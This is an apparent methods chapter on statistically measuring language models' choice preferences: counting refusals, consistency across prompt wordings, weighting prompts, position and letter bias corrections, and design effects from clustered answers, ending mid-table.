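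Researchers must also decide how to count refusals. Scherrer and colleagues excluded invalid answers and entered a rate of 50 per cent for any form that produced no valid answer. Suppose a model picks one action 60 per cent of the time on four forms and never answers the other two. The average becomes 57 per cent, which understates the preference the model showed when it answered. Excluding invalid answers can also exaggerate a preference. If nine of ten replies to one form are refusals, the single valid reply sets that form's rate at either 0 or 100 per cent. Researchers should therefore report refusals separately and check whether the result holds without the affected forms.

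### Two models with the same average

A model that picks the safer portfolio 60 per cent of the time on every form of the prompt has the same average as one that picks it every time on half the forms and 20 per cent of the time on the rest.

Scherrer and colleagues use two further measures to tell such models apart. Both rely on entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a choice:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over the actions

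It is 0 when the model always makes the same choice and 1 when two options are equally likely. The average question-form-specific entropy, or QF-E, is the mean entropy over the individual forms:

QF-E = (1/|Z|) Σ H[A | z(x)]

where |Z| is the number of forms and A is the set of actions. Question-form consistency, or QF-C, measures how closely the forms agree:

QF-C = 1 − (1/|Z|) Σ KL(p(A | z(x)) ‖ p̄)

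KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and p̄ is the unweighted average of the forms' distributions. If all the forms have the same choice rate, QF-C is 1.

| | Steady model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rate on half the forms | 60% | 100% |
| Choice rate on the other half | 60% | 20% |
| Averaged choice rate | 60% | 60% |
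| QF-E | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| QF-C | 1.00 | 0.39 |

For the split model, the entropies of the two groups of forms are 0 and 0.72, which average 0.36. Their divergences from the 60 per cent average are 0.74 and 0.48, which average 0.61, so QF-C is 0.39. The average entropy and the average divergence add up to 0.97, the entropy of a 60 to 40 split. With equal weights, they always add up to the entropy of the average distribution. The two measures therefore split the total uncertainty into sampling noise and prompt effects, much as s² and t² did in the earlier statistical model.

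Scherrer and colleagues set thresholds at a QF-E of 0.7, roughly an 80 to 20 split, and a QF-C of 0.6. By these thresholds, the steady model is consistent but uncertain, and the split model is certain but inconsistent. They warn that models like the split one are hard to interpret, because the model seems to hold a definite belief under each form of the question, but these beliefs contradict each other.

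Small samples make any model look less consistent than it is, because the observed rates differ by chance. With ten answers to each of six forms, the steady model would score about 0.94 on average.

### Which population of prompts

The 60 per cent figure for the split model depends on giving the two groups of forms equal weight. If three-quarters of real users phrase the question in the second way, and the forms are weighted to match, the average is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40 per cent, and the model leans towards the riskier portfolio. The steady model stays at 60 per cent under any weights.

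An averaged choice rate is always an average over some population of prompts, even if the researcher never names one. Scherrer and colleagues let the analyst decide how to weight the prompts, because nobody has a good model of how a typical user asks a question. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) treats all meaning-preserving versions of a prompt as equally likely. This is convenient, but people may use some versions much more often than others.

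An average that weights every prompt equally also depends on how the researcher draws up the list. If the list has 80 paraphrases and 20 changes of layout, paraphrases get 80 per cent of the weight. If the researcher instead gives each kind of change the same total weight, paraphrases get 50 per cent. Adding 20 near-copies of one wording would change the first average considerably and the second much less.

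How to weight the prompts depends on the claim being made. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool favours certain candidates needs prompts like those recruiters send, in roughly the same proportions. Privacy rules often prevent access to records of real prompts, so Chataigner and colleagues based their kinds of rewrite on published studies of language. Someone who wants to describe a model's general tendency has no natural population of prompts to match, so it is better to report the choice rate for each kind of prompt as well as the average.

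A weighted average must lie between the lowest and highest of the rates that go into it. If the true rate is above 50 per cent for every kind of prompt, the average will therefore be above 50 per cent too, whatever the weights. If some rates are above 50 per cent and others below, the direction of the preference may depend on the weights, and the researcher should show the average under more than one set.

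### How to spend a limited budget

Messing gives a formula for dividing a budget among test items, prompt variants and repeated answers. For a single question put to one model at a fixed temperature, it reduces to

error variance = (variance of prompt effects)/V + (noise variance)/(V × R)

where V is the number of prompts and R is the number of answers to each. Adding prompts shrinks both terms. The table shows the typical error from 400 answers if prompt effects vary as much as they did among the four invented portfolio wordings.

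| Prompts | Answers to each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1 points |
| 20 | 20 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.4 points |

Asking 100 prompts four times each gives an estimate nearly as precise as asking 400 prompts once each, and the repeats let the researcher separate prompt effects from noise. Messing recommends a small pilot study to estimate the variance from each source before collecting the rest of the answers.

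On MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, Messing found that differences between questions explained most of the uncertainty and prompt wording explained under 3 per cent, so the first priority for spending was more questions. A researcher studying one particular choice cannot add questions and has to spend the money on more prompts instead.

ReliableEval, a method by Lior and colleagues, estimates how many prompts are enough. The researcher first sets a margin of error; Lior and colleagues suggest one percentage point. The researcher then runs a reference model on the whole benchmark under many versions of the prompt, 100 in the paper's experiments, and treats the resulting mean and variance as the true values. Next, the researcher draws smaller subsets of these versions and finds the smallest size at which 95 per cent of subsets give estimates within the margin. On two other benchmarks,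 GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many versions as the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a cheap model may give a safe estimate of how many versions an expensive one needs.

A one-point margin is realistic for a benchmark score, which averages over many questions, but very hard to achieve for a single choice. With the prompt effects in the portfolio example, a researcher would need about 290 prompts to come within one point 95 per cent of the time, even with unlimited answers to each prompt. Coming within five points as often would take only 12 prompts.

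The reference set should also be several times larger than the number of prompts the method gives. If the reference set has only 100 prompts, a subset of all 100 has no error by construction, so the method can never give a number above 100. In the portfolio example, it would give about 75 prompts for a one-point margin instead of 290.

### Borrowing strength across prompts and questions

Running every prompt on every question quickly becomes expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a method called PromptEval that runs a small fraction of the combinations and predicts the rest. In its simplest form it uses the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

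P(template i gives a correct answer to question j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θᵢ − βⱼ)])

θᵢ is how favourable template i is, and βⱼ is how hard question j is. If a template does well on hard questions, the model predicts that it would also do well on untested easy ones. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, such as its line breaks or its sentence embedding, so that the results for one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

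The method has four steps:

1. Choose combinations at random, while keeping the number of trials per template and per question roughly equal.
2. Fit the θ and β values to the observed answers.
3. Combine the observed answers with predictions for the missing ones to get a score for each template.
4. Use these scores to estimate the distribution of performance over all the templates.

With 100 templates on MMLU, PromptEval estimated this distribution from about as many answers as running the benchmark twice with a single template would take. It needed few answers to estimate the middle of the distribution and more to estimate the extremes. Its advantage over plain averages for each template shrank when Maia Polo and colleagues cut the number of templates to a fifth. The method also takes the set of templates as given, so it doesn't help choose them.

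### What changes when the outcome is a choice

To use these methods for preferences, a researcher has to replace "correct" with "picked option X". X must refer to the content of the option, such as the safer portfolio, and not to the letter A or the first position. ReliableEval needs little other change because it works with any numerical score.

PromptEval needs more care when applied to preferences, because they lack the common direction that an answer key gives to benchmark questions. With an answer key, a clear template may raise the chance of a correct answer on most questions. A mixed set of choices, such as a kayak against a horse and a carbon tax against an interest-rate rise, has no common direction. A wording could push the model towards the kayak in one pair and away from the tax in the other, and whether these effects add up or cancel depends on which option the researcher happened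 to code as 1. A single θ for each template would then be meaningless.

The problem disappears if the choices share a dimension. In 50 choices between a safer and a riskier portfolio, for example, the researcher can code the safer one as 1 each time, so that θ measures how much a wording encourages caution. In a similar case, Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge four models' responses against a competitor's under 100 different instructions, and coded a win for the model under test as 1. Some instructions made GPT-4o-mini favour all four models more, but their ranking still changed under 36 per cent of the instructions.

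With only one pair of options, the researcher has no data from other questions and can rely only on repeated answers and similarities between wordings. If the researcher needs only the averaged choice rate, a plain average over a balanced sample of prompts is enough. PromptEval is more useful for estimating how much the choice rate varies between prompts.

Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile of benchmark scores across prompts as the score an expert prompt writer could achieve, but the 95th percentile of a choice rate only shows how far wording can push the model towards X.

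### Studying the spread

"Opinion fuzzing", a proposal on LessWrong, would put one question to several models in 4 to 20 phrasings, with the models also playing different roles, such as an expert or a sceptic. The researcher would treat the variation between answers as a result and look for patterns in it before averaging them. In a made-up example about whether American solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030, asking whether the target "is achievable" raises the estimated probability by about 12 percentage points.

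The idea of averaging answers comes from forecasting, where combining several models and repeated answers has helped competitors win prizes. Forecasters can check whether averaging helped once they know what happened, but a preference has no outcome to check against. Averaging over models would describe the group rather than any one model, and asking a model to play a role, such as a sceptic, changes whose preference it is expressing. To study one model's preferences, a researcher should keep the model and role fixed and vary only the phrasing.

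The proposal also suggests having a language model direct the sampling, starting with a broad sweep and then using most of the samples to follow up surprising results. This is a good way to find which words matter, but it fills the sample with unusual prompts. The researcher would have to restore the original weights before averaging, or average only the results from the broad sweep.

### Stable rankings and close choices

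Mazeika and colleagues fitted a score to each outcome in a large set and checked whether rewording the questions changed the scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They asked the questions in seven languages, altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They also tried different labels for the options and replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with phrasings such as "Which of these choices would you select?" They compared the scores from each pair of variations and found high correlations throughout, using randomly generated scores as a baseline.

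This is good evidence that the broad order of the outcomes doesn't depend on one phrasing. But the outcomes ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. With a range that wide, two wordings can agree closely on the whole ranking and still disagree about the order of outcomes ranked next to each other.

Suppose the outcomes' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to every score. The scores from two wordings would correlate at about 0.98. A wording would almost never reverse the order of two outcomes whose true scores are 2 points apart, but it would reverse the order of two that are 0.1 apart about 32 per cent of the time.

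The fitting process also hides some instability. Each score draws on comparisons with many other outcomes, so a wording that favours an outcome in one comparison and harms it in another may leave its score unchanged. The correlation shows whether an outcome keeps its overall position, but not whether the choice rate for a particular pair stays the same.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* varied the deployment context instead of the wording and found that rankings of 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 on average between contexts. Yet 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Agreement could be much weaker among outcomes of a single type. For Qwen3-30B, rankings of outcomes that involved saving or extending human lives correlated at 0.80 on average and at only 0.42 in the worst pair of contexts.

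A high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that a choice rate of 55 or 60 per cent reflects a preference that would hold under other wordings. A better check would be to divide the wordings into two halves, use one half to find the pairs with choice rates between 40 and 60 per cent, and count how often the other half gives the same majority choice for those pairs.

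## Swapping order and labels, and what an even split means

A choice rate near 50 per cent can come from a model that ignores the content of the options. If a model always answers "A", and the researcher puts the safer of two portfolios behind "A" in half the prompts, the model picks the safer portfolio half the time. Counterbalancing, which means showing each option equally often in each position or under each label, stops this habit from looking like a preference but makes it look like indifference.

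A researcher can tell the two apart by keeping the results for each order. Let a be the rate at which the model chooses option X when X comes first, and b the rate when X comes second. Then

preference estimate = (a + b)/2

position effect = (a − b)/2

The preference estimate is the choice rate averaged over the two orders. The position effect is positive if the model favours the option listed first and negative if it favours the one listed second.

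| Behaviour | a | b | Preference estimate | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always answers "A", the first option | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prefers X weakly, ignores position | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Prefers X weakly, favours the first option | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A model that always answers "A" has a position lock, meaning it gives the same letter whichever option that letter labels. Its preference estimate is the same as that of a model that answers at random, and only the position effect distinguishes the two.

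### Letter or position

Most prompts list "A" first, so swapping the two portfolios changes both the letter and the position of each. Researchers disagree about whether the letter or the position causes the bias. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews conflicting evidence. One team found that letters matter more than positions, another found that 43 models favoured "A" even when the order was random, and a third found that models favour whichever option comes last. *CalibraEval* (2024) treats swapping positions and swapping labels as separate operations, which together give four versions of any two-option question.

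A researcher who only wants the preference estimate doesn't need to settle this dispute. A single swap moves X from first place and "A" to second place and "B", so averaging the two results offsets both the order bias and the label bias. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) uses the general version of this remedy as its baseline, averaging each option's predicted probability over different arrangements. Trying every arrangement of n options takes n! prompts, while rotating the options takes only n. *GYROval* concludes that rearranging the options is the only workable remedy for researchers who receive only text from a commercial model. Telling the model that the order is random does not remove the bias.

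### How often position decides the answer

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models saw each pair in both orders. Żatuchin counted a pair as decided by content if the model chose the same text both times, and as decided by position if it chose the same position both times. The share of pairs decided by position ranged from 8 to 84 per cent across 27 runs, with a median of 40 per cent.

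The direction of the bias also varied. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92 per cent of the time in one run, while GPT-3.5 chose it only 11 per cent of the time in another. When the experimenters repeated that GPT-3.5 run on the same day, the figure was 49 per cent.

Habits such as choosing by position pull choice rates towards one half. When Llama chose between its own product descriptions and others, position decided 72 per cent of the pairs. Llama chose its own text in 63 per cent of all trials, but in 83 per cent of the pairs that content decided.

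Each pair had only one trial in each order, which makes both the 40 per cent and the 83 per cent hard to interpret. A model that chooses between the options with equal probability picks the same position twice in half of all pairs, so doing so in 40 per cent of pairs doesn't show bias by itself, though a first-choice rate of 11 or 92 per cent does. Discarding these pairs also exaggerates weak preferences. A model that picks X 60 per cent of the time regardless of order will pick X twice in 36 per cent of pairs and the other option twice in 16 per cent, so X wins 69 per cent of the pairs that remain.

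### The case that a lock expresses indifference

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders when they fitted utilities to 500 outcomes. They argue that this average gives the right answer for a locked model, which picks the same letter in both orders. A model with no preference still has to reply "A" or "B", so it could alternate or settle on one letter as a placeholder. In a sample of comparisons where neither outcome clearly won, GPT-4o often chose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". If the letter is a placeholder, the average correctly scores the model at 50 per cent.

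As evidence, they fitted utility models with and without averaging over the orders, and found that averaging markedly improved predictions of held-out choices across a wide range of language models. They also offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 on offer it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both.

The improved predictions are weak evidence that the letter habit expresses indifference. Averaging removes any letter habit unrelated to the outcomes, so the predictions should improve even if the habit is simply a bias. The dollar example is better evidence, because GPT-4o clearly responded to the options and locked onto "A" at $3,000, between two sums where its preference was obvious. Still, the example shows only that the point of indifference lies between $1,000 and $10,000. At $3,000 the model might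 prefer the money, but too weakly to overcome its habit of answering "A".

Buchanan and Foster provide a more direct test with 170 menus that offer the same portfolio under both letters, so the model has nothing to prefer. They score the result from 0, when one letter gets all the probability, to 1, when the letters share it equally. Nine of their twelve models averaged below 0.1, where 0.1 corresponds to a 95 to 5 split. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000. When the options are identical, most of these models therefore put nearly all the probability on one letter instead of splitting it evenly, as Mazeika and colleagues' account predicts.

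### The case that a lock hides a preference

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) compares a locked model to a student who always ticks the first answer without reading anything. If an examiner reverses the order of the answers on half the papers, the student appears to choose each answer equally often, and the examiner mistakes this for balanced judgement.

They put 18 dilemmas to nine models in Korean. Each dilemma set two values against each other, such as loyalty and fairness, and no legal or safety rule settled the answer. Every model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 under each labelling. Won and colleagues summarised the choices with a concentration index:

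index = average over dilemmas of 2 × |choice rate − 0.5|

The index is 0 if every choice rate is 50 per cent and 1 if the model always makes the same choice on each dilemma. A dilemma also counted as locked if the majority letter was the same under both labellings. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, which gave a choice rate of exactly 50 per cent. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and chose the same option 93 per cent of the time.

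The three models with the lowest index also had the most locks. Won and colleagues tested these models again in settings that allowed more reasoning. They had originally run the Claude models through a subscription command-line program and DeepSeek through an agent program with a tight output limit. The second setting was the raw API, through which developers send prompts directly, and the third enabled reasoning.

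| Model | Measure | Original client | Raw API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Concentration index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Concentration index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Share locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| | Concentration index | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

DeepSeek has no middle figure because it returns an empty answer when it has no reasoning budget. It looked almost perfectly neutral through its original client, but with reasoning enabled it had clear tendencies on most of the same dilemmas.

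Reasoning does not explain all of this. The whole rise in Opus's index came with the move from the command-line program to the raw API, and reasoning was off in both. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts, and the last fall in its locked share, from 0.39 to 0.22, is a difference of only three dilemmas. Buchanan and Foster found that asking small models to explain themselves before answering often made the bias worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of one answer over the other.

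Across the nine models, the locked share and the index had a correlation of −0.986. Won and colleagues warn that this correlation follows partly from how the index is calculated. A locked dilemma has a choice rate near 50 per cent and adds almost nothing to the index, so the index can hardly exceed one minus the locked share. For Opus this ceiling was 0.39, and the index was 0.34. Won and colleagues put more weight on the results from the other settings, and on how strongly a model chooses when it isn't locked. On the seven dilemmas where Opus's letter followed the content, its index was 0.62.

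Some apparent locks also arise by chance. If a model chose each answer by tossing a fair coin, 20 answers would have a 41.2 per cent chance of a majority for "A", the same for "B", and a 17.6 per cent chance of a tie. The same label would therefore win under both labellings with probability 2 × 0.412², or 33.9 per cent, which is about 6 dilemmas in 18. DeepSeek's 18 locks and Opus's 11 are well above this level, but Sonnet's 9 are not, so Won and colleagues leave its case undecided.

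They recommend a five-step check:

1. Ask every question in both orders.
2. Record whether the majority letter stays the same.
3. Report the share of locked questions next to every concentration index.
4. Compare that share, including its margin of error, with the share expected by chance, and don't interpret a low index until this comparison has ruled out a lock.
5. If locks are common, also report the index for the questions on which the answer followed the content.

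The last figure describes only those questions. Selecting them tends to leave out the model's weakest preferences, so it cannot replace the overall index.

The check also depends on reading the answers correctly. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 26 refusals or hedges, such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The original parsing software extracted a letter from each of these and reported a lock that did not exist. A neutral answer option would have let the model decline openly.

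### How far the two accounts conflict

Mazeika and colleagues score a lock as an even preference, while Won and colleagues treat it as a failed measurement. Each interpretation can be right for some locks. The menus with identical portfolios show that indifference often produces a lock, but not that every lock comes from indifference. DeepSeek was locked on all 18 dilemmas through one client and on only 4 with reasoning enabled, so its original even split cannot mean that it is generally indifferent to these dilemmas.

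However, Won and colleagues have not shown that the model already had the preference when it was locked. A model might have no preference when it answers at once and form one while it reasons. They accept that no setting reveals a model's true values, and claim only that the locked result measures the letter rather than the choice.

Most of the evidence on both sides fits a simple account in which the letter pushes the model towards one answer, the content pushes it towards an option, and the stronger push determines the choice. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments with seven open-weight models, position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 14 per cent of comparisons when the higher return came with higher risk, and 42 per cent when their fitted utility function rated the portfolios as equal.

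Even on these supposedly equal menus, the content shifted the log-odds by an average of 1.8, enough to produce a choice rate of 86 per cent in a model with no position bias. That average includes menus on which the model followed the content, so the shift was probably smaller on those where it locked onto one letter. Locking shows only that the preference is weaker than the letter bias. The model is close to indifferent if that bias is small, but if it is large, the model may have a considerable preference that never changes its majority answer.

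Adding questions with obvious answers helps interpret a lock. GPT-4o's choices at $1,000 and $10,000 show that it was responding to the options, so its lock at $3,000 probably reflects a close choice. If a model answers "B" even when "A" is better in every respect, we can't infer its preferences from an even split on harder questions. Won and colleagues' dilemmas deliberately had no obvious answers, so they cannot provide this check.

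### A weak preference under a strong letter bias

A short derivation shows how much a letter bias can hide. Let m be the preference for X in log-odds and L the bias towards "A". If the two simply add up, then

log-odds of choosing X = m + L when X is "A"

log-odds of choosing X = m − L when X is "B"

A log-odds value z corresponds to a choice rate of 1/(1 + e^−z). With m = 0.3, the results are as follows.

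| Letter bias L | Rate when X is "A" | Rate when X is "B" | Average rate | Average log-odds | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.3 | 170 |
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.332 | 0.559 | 0.3 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.154 | 0.532 | 0.3 | 410 |
| 4 | 0.987 | 0.024 | 0.505 | 0.3 | 2,450 |

The last column gives the number of answers, split equally between the orders, that would put the average rate 1.96 standard errors from one half. With no letter bias, the preference raises the choice rate from 50 to 57.4 per cent. With a bias of 4, it raises the rate under "A" only from 98.2 to 98.7 per cent and the rate under "B" from 1.8 to 2.4 per cent, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less near 0 or 1 than near one half.

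Averaging the log-odds avoids this compression, since (m + L) and (m − L) always average to m. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting position bias in models that act as judges, also proves that averaging the log-odds of the two orders recovers the preference, while averaging the probabilities pulls the estimate towards one half whenever order has an effect. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) extends the log-odds correction to longer lists by rotating every option through every position.

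Averaging probabilities shrinks a preference for a single prompt without reversing it, but can reverse the overall preference across several prompts. Suppose one wording has a preference of 0.6 and a letter bias of 4, and another has a preference of −0.2 and no bias. The average log-odds are 0.2 in favour of X. However, the two wordings' average rates of choosing X are 51.1 and 45.0 per cent, which combine to 48.1 per cent, a slight majority against X. The wording with the strong letter bias has almost no influence on this result.

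Whether to average choice rates or log-odds depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know what a hiring tool will do needs choice rates. With a preference of 0.3, a bias of 4 and candidates in random order, the tool would choose the favoured side about 10,700 more times than the other in a million decisions. If the tool always listed that side first, it would choose that side 98.7 per cent of the time, so the order would matter far more than the preference. A researcher who wants to know how the content affects the model needs the log-odds.

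### Recovering log-odds from sampled answers

Log-odds are easy to average when the researcher can read the model's logits or token probabilities. Buchanan and Foster take the gap between the logits for "A" and "B", subtract the same gap for the mirrored menu, and halve the result. Sampled answers are harder to average because a count of 20 out of 20 gives infinite log-odds. In the example above, where the model has a preference of 0.3 and a bias of 4, it would answer "A" all 40 times in 47 per cent of experiments with 20 answers in each order. A run of identical letters, like Opus's 40 answers of "B", is therefore compatible with a weak preference.

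One solution is to fit a logistic regression to all the answers, with one term for the content and another for the letter. Buchanan and Foster do this for commercial models. With a single question, the researcher can also pair each answer from one order with an answer from the other, and keep only the pairs in which the model chose the same option twice. In those pairs, the odds in favour of X are

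ab / [(1 − a)(1 − b)] = e^(2m)

The letter bias cancels, leaving log-odds of 2m, so halving them gives m. The doubling also explains why discarding pairs decided by position raised 60 per cent to 69. With a preference of 0.3, X wins 65 per cent of the remaining pairs whatever the bias. But with a bias of 4, only about 37 pairs in 1,000 remain, so the method removes the distortion but does not recover the information lost to the bias.

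All of these corrections assume that the letter bias is the same in both orders and doesn't depend on the content. The bias can change a lot from one set of questions to another. For Qwen 3 8B, Buchanan and Foster estimated a bias of 0.30 towards the first option on one set of portfolio menus and an average of 0.99 towards the second on randomly drawn sets. A researcher therefore has to swap the options in every question, rather than measure the bias once and subtract it everywhere.

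### Separating the biases with four prompts

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) applied a similar correction directly to the log-probabilities of Google's Gemma 4-e4b. The model read two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", as the answer to the same question. One document was labelled an older official guideline and the other a recent team update. Fitch wanted to separate the effects of this framing, the reading order, and any preference for the words themselves.

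Each pair of words appeared in four prompts. In every prompt, Fitch measured e, the log-probability of "Waterfall" minus that of "Agile". If w is the preference for the word "Waterfall", f the pull of the recent update and s the pull of the second document, then the four results are:

| Prompt | First document | Second document | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older: Agile | Recent: Waterfall | e₁ = w + f + s |
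| 2 | Recent: Waterfall | Older: Agile | e₂ = w + f − s |
| 3 | Older: Waterfall | Recent: Agile | e₃ = w − f − s |
| 4 | Recent: Agile | Older: Waterfall | e₄ = w − f + s |

Adding and subtracting the results isolates each effect:

word preference = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/4

framing = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/4

position = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)/4

A fourth combination, (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄)/4, serves as a check and should be close to zero if the effects are additive. In the condition Fitch considered cleanest, the averages over 13 word pairs were 1.054 for framing, −0.265 for position, 0.003 for word preference and 0.011 for the check. The model therefore favoured the recent update and, more weakly, whichever document came first. The check is slightly less reassuring than it looks because Fitch had excluded a fourteenth pair for failing it in this same condition.

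In pilot tests without full counterbalancing, word preferences created a false effect of 1.58, six times the position effect in the clean condition. Swapping only the order of the documents would not have removed this false effect, because each word would still have been paired with the same framing.

The same design separates letter from position in the portfolio question. The letters "A" and "B" replace the two words, and the two portfolios replace the framings. Take a model with a preference of 0.3 for the safer portfolio, a bias of 3 towards the letter "A" and a bias of 1 towards the first option. Its log-odds of answering "A" are:

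| Portfolio behind "A" | "A" comes first | "A" comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Riskier | 3.7 | 1.7 |

The average of all four cells is the letter bias, 3. Half the difference between the row averages is the preference, 0.3, and half the difference between the column averages is the position bias, 1. An ordinary swap, in which "A" always comes first, uses only the left-hand column. It gives the same preference but combines the letter and position biases into a single bias of 4. Counting majority answers would not detect the preference, because the majority answer would be "A" in every cell.

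Fitch repeated the experiment in ten conditions that varied the documents' headings and wording while keeping the disagreement the same. Gemma favoured the first document in all ten, but the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. These results come from one small model and a narrow set of project-management terms. Even so, because the effect varied fivefold, a researcher who averages over many wordings should swap the options within each one, instead of giving half the wordings one order and half the other.

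## Testing whether the average differs from chance

Suppose a researcher asks about the two portfolios in 40 wordings and collects 25 answers to each. The model picks the safer portfolio, X, in 55 per cent of the 1,000 answers. This is strong evidence of a weak preference if the answers are independent. But if the wordings push the model in different directions, they may be no more informative than 170 independent answers, and the result could easily be chance.

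### The null hypothesis

Let p(z) be the long-run choice rate for X on prompt z. The null hypothesis is that its mean over the population of prompts is one half:

H₀: E[p(z)] = 0.5

The population is the set of prompts the researcher wants to describe, with weights the researcher has chosen, and the 40 wordings are a sample from it. The hypothesis does not require every prompt to have a rate of 50 per cent; it would also be true if half the prompts had a rate of 80 per cent and the other half 20 per cent.

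Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about this mean, because a wording that happens to favour X shifts all 25 answers to it towards X. In the extreme case, where a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the last 24 answers to each prompt add nothing and the researcher has 40 observations.

A researcher can also make a narrower claim, that the average over these 40 wordings is not 50 per cent. Differences between the wordings then cause no error, because the sample contains all of them, but the result cannot be generalised to other wordings. The right analysis depends on which claim the researcher is making. *GYROval* notes in its review of statistical practice that whether to allow for clustering depends on how the researcher samples, and that correlation between answers is not a sufficient reason by itself.

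### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of variance in choices that comes from differences between prompts. In the example, a single choice has a variance of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. If ρ is 0.2, the variance between prompts is about 0.05, so the prompts' long-run rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the cost of clustering as a design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of an average. With m answers to each prompt,

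design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The test statistic z is the average's distance from 50 per cent divided by the standard error, and a value beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the researcher treats all the answers as independent, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 points, and z is 5/1.58, or about 3.2. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the standard error grows by a factor of √5.8 to 3.8 points and z falls to about 1.3.

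As with the typical error earlier, 1,000 answers are worth more when the researcher spreads them over more prompts.

| Prompts | Answers to each | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 5.8 | 172 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 | 1.9 |
| 250 | 4 | 1.6 | 625 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 3.2 |

Even with unlimited answers to each of the 40 prompts, z would rise only to 1.4.

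Ignoring the clustering produces many false positives. If the true mean were 50 per cent, a researcher who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would find a significant preference about 42 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. With 100 answers to each prompt, the false positive rate would be 67 per cent.

A lower intraclass correlation makes the problem less severe. For the four invented portfolio wordings in the earlier example, ρ is about 0.03. With that value, the 40 prompts would give a z of 2.4, and the preference would be significant. The researcher therefore has to estimate ρ, which takes at least two answers to some of the prompts. With only one answer to each prompt, a test of the mean doesn't require estimating ρ, because the spread of the answers already includes both prompt effects and sampling noise.

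### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains it with a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper. Two experimenters want to know whether people spell nouns better than verbs, when in fact there is no difference. Each tests many participants on a few randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference, but one finds that nouns are easier and the other that verbs are. Both results may be correct for the words tested, but the experimenters can't generalise them to all nouns and verbs, because the analysis allowed for variation between people but not between words.

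Statisticians call a factor fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels tested, and random if those levels are a sample from a larger population. Clark's experimenters treated words as fixed and then drew a conclusion that required treating them as random. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated tests that ignore variation between items, such as words, or between participants. In extreme cases, the rate of false positives was at least ten times the intended rate.

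Ball and colleagues show how the fallacy affects research on language models. They asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in a list, using 500 fresh lists for each condition. With lists of 15 items, the model was right 61 per cent of the time when the question came before the list and 89 per cent when it came after. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the lower figure, but it accounts only for the random choice of lists. Ball and colleagues therefore call such a margin a lower bound on the true uncertainty about how well the model counts.

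### How much variation comes from prompts

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* measured prompt effects and sampling noise. It asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and collecting 100 answers to each. It then fitted a statistical model that divided the variance in the ideas' originality and number among four sources.

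| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
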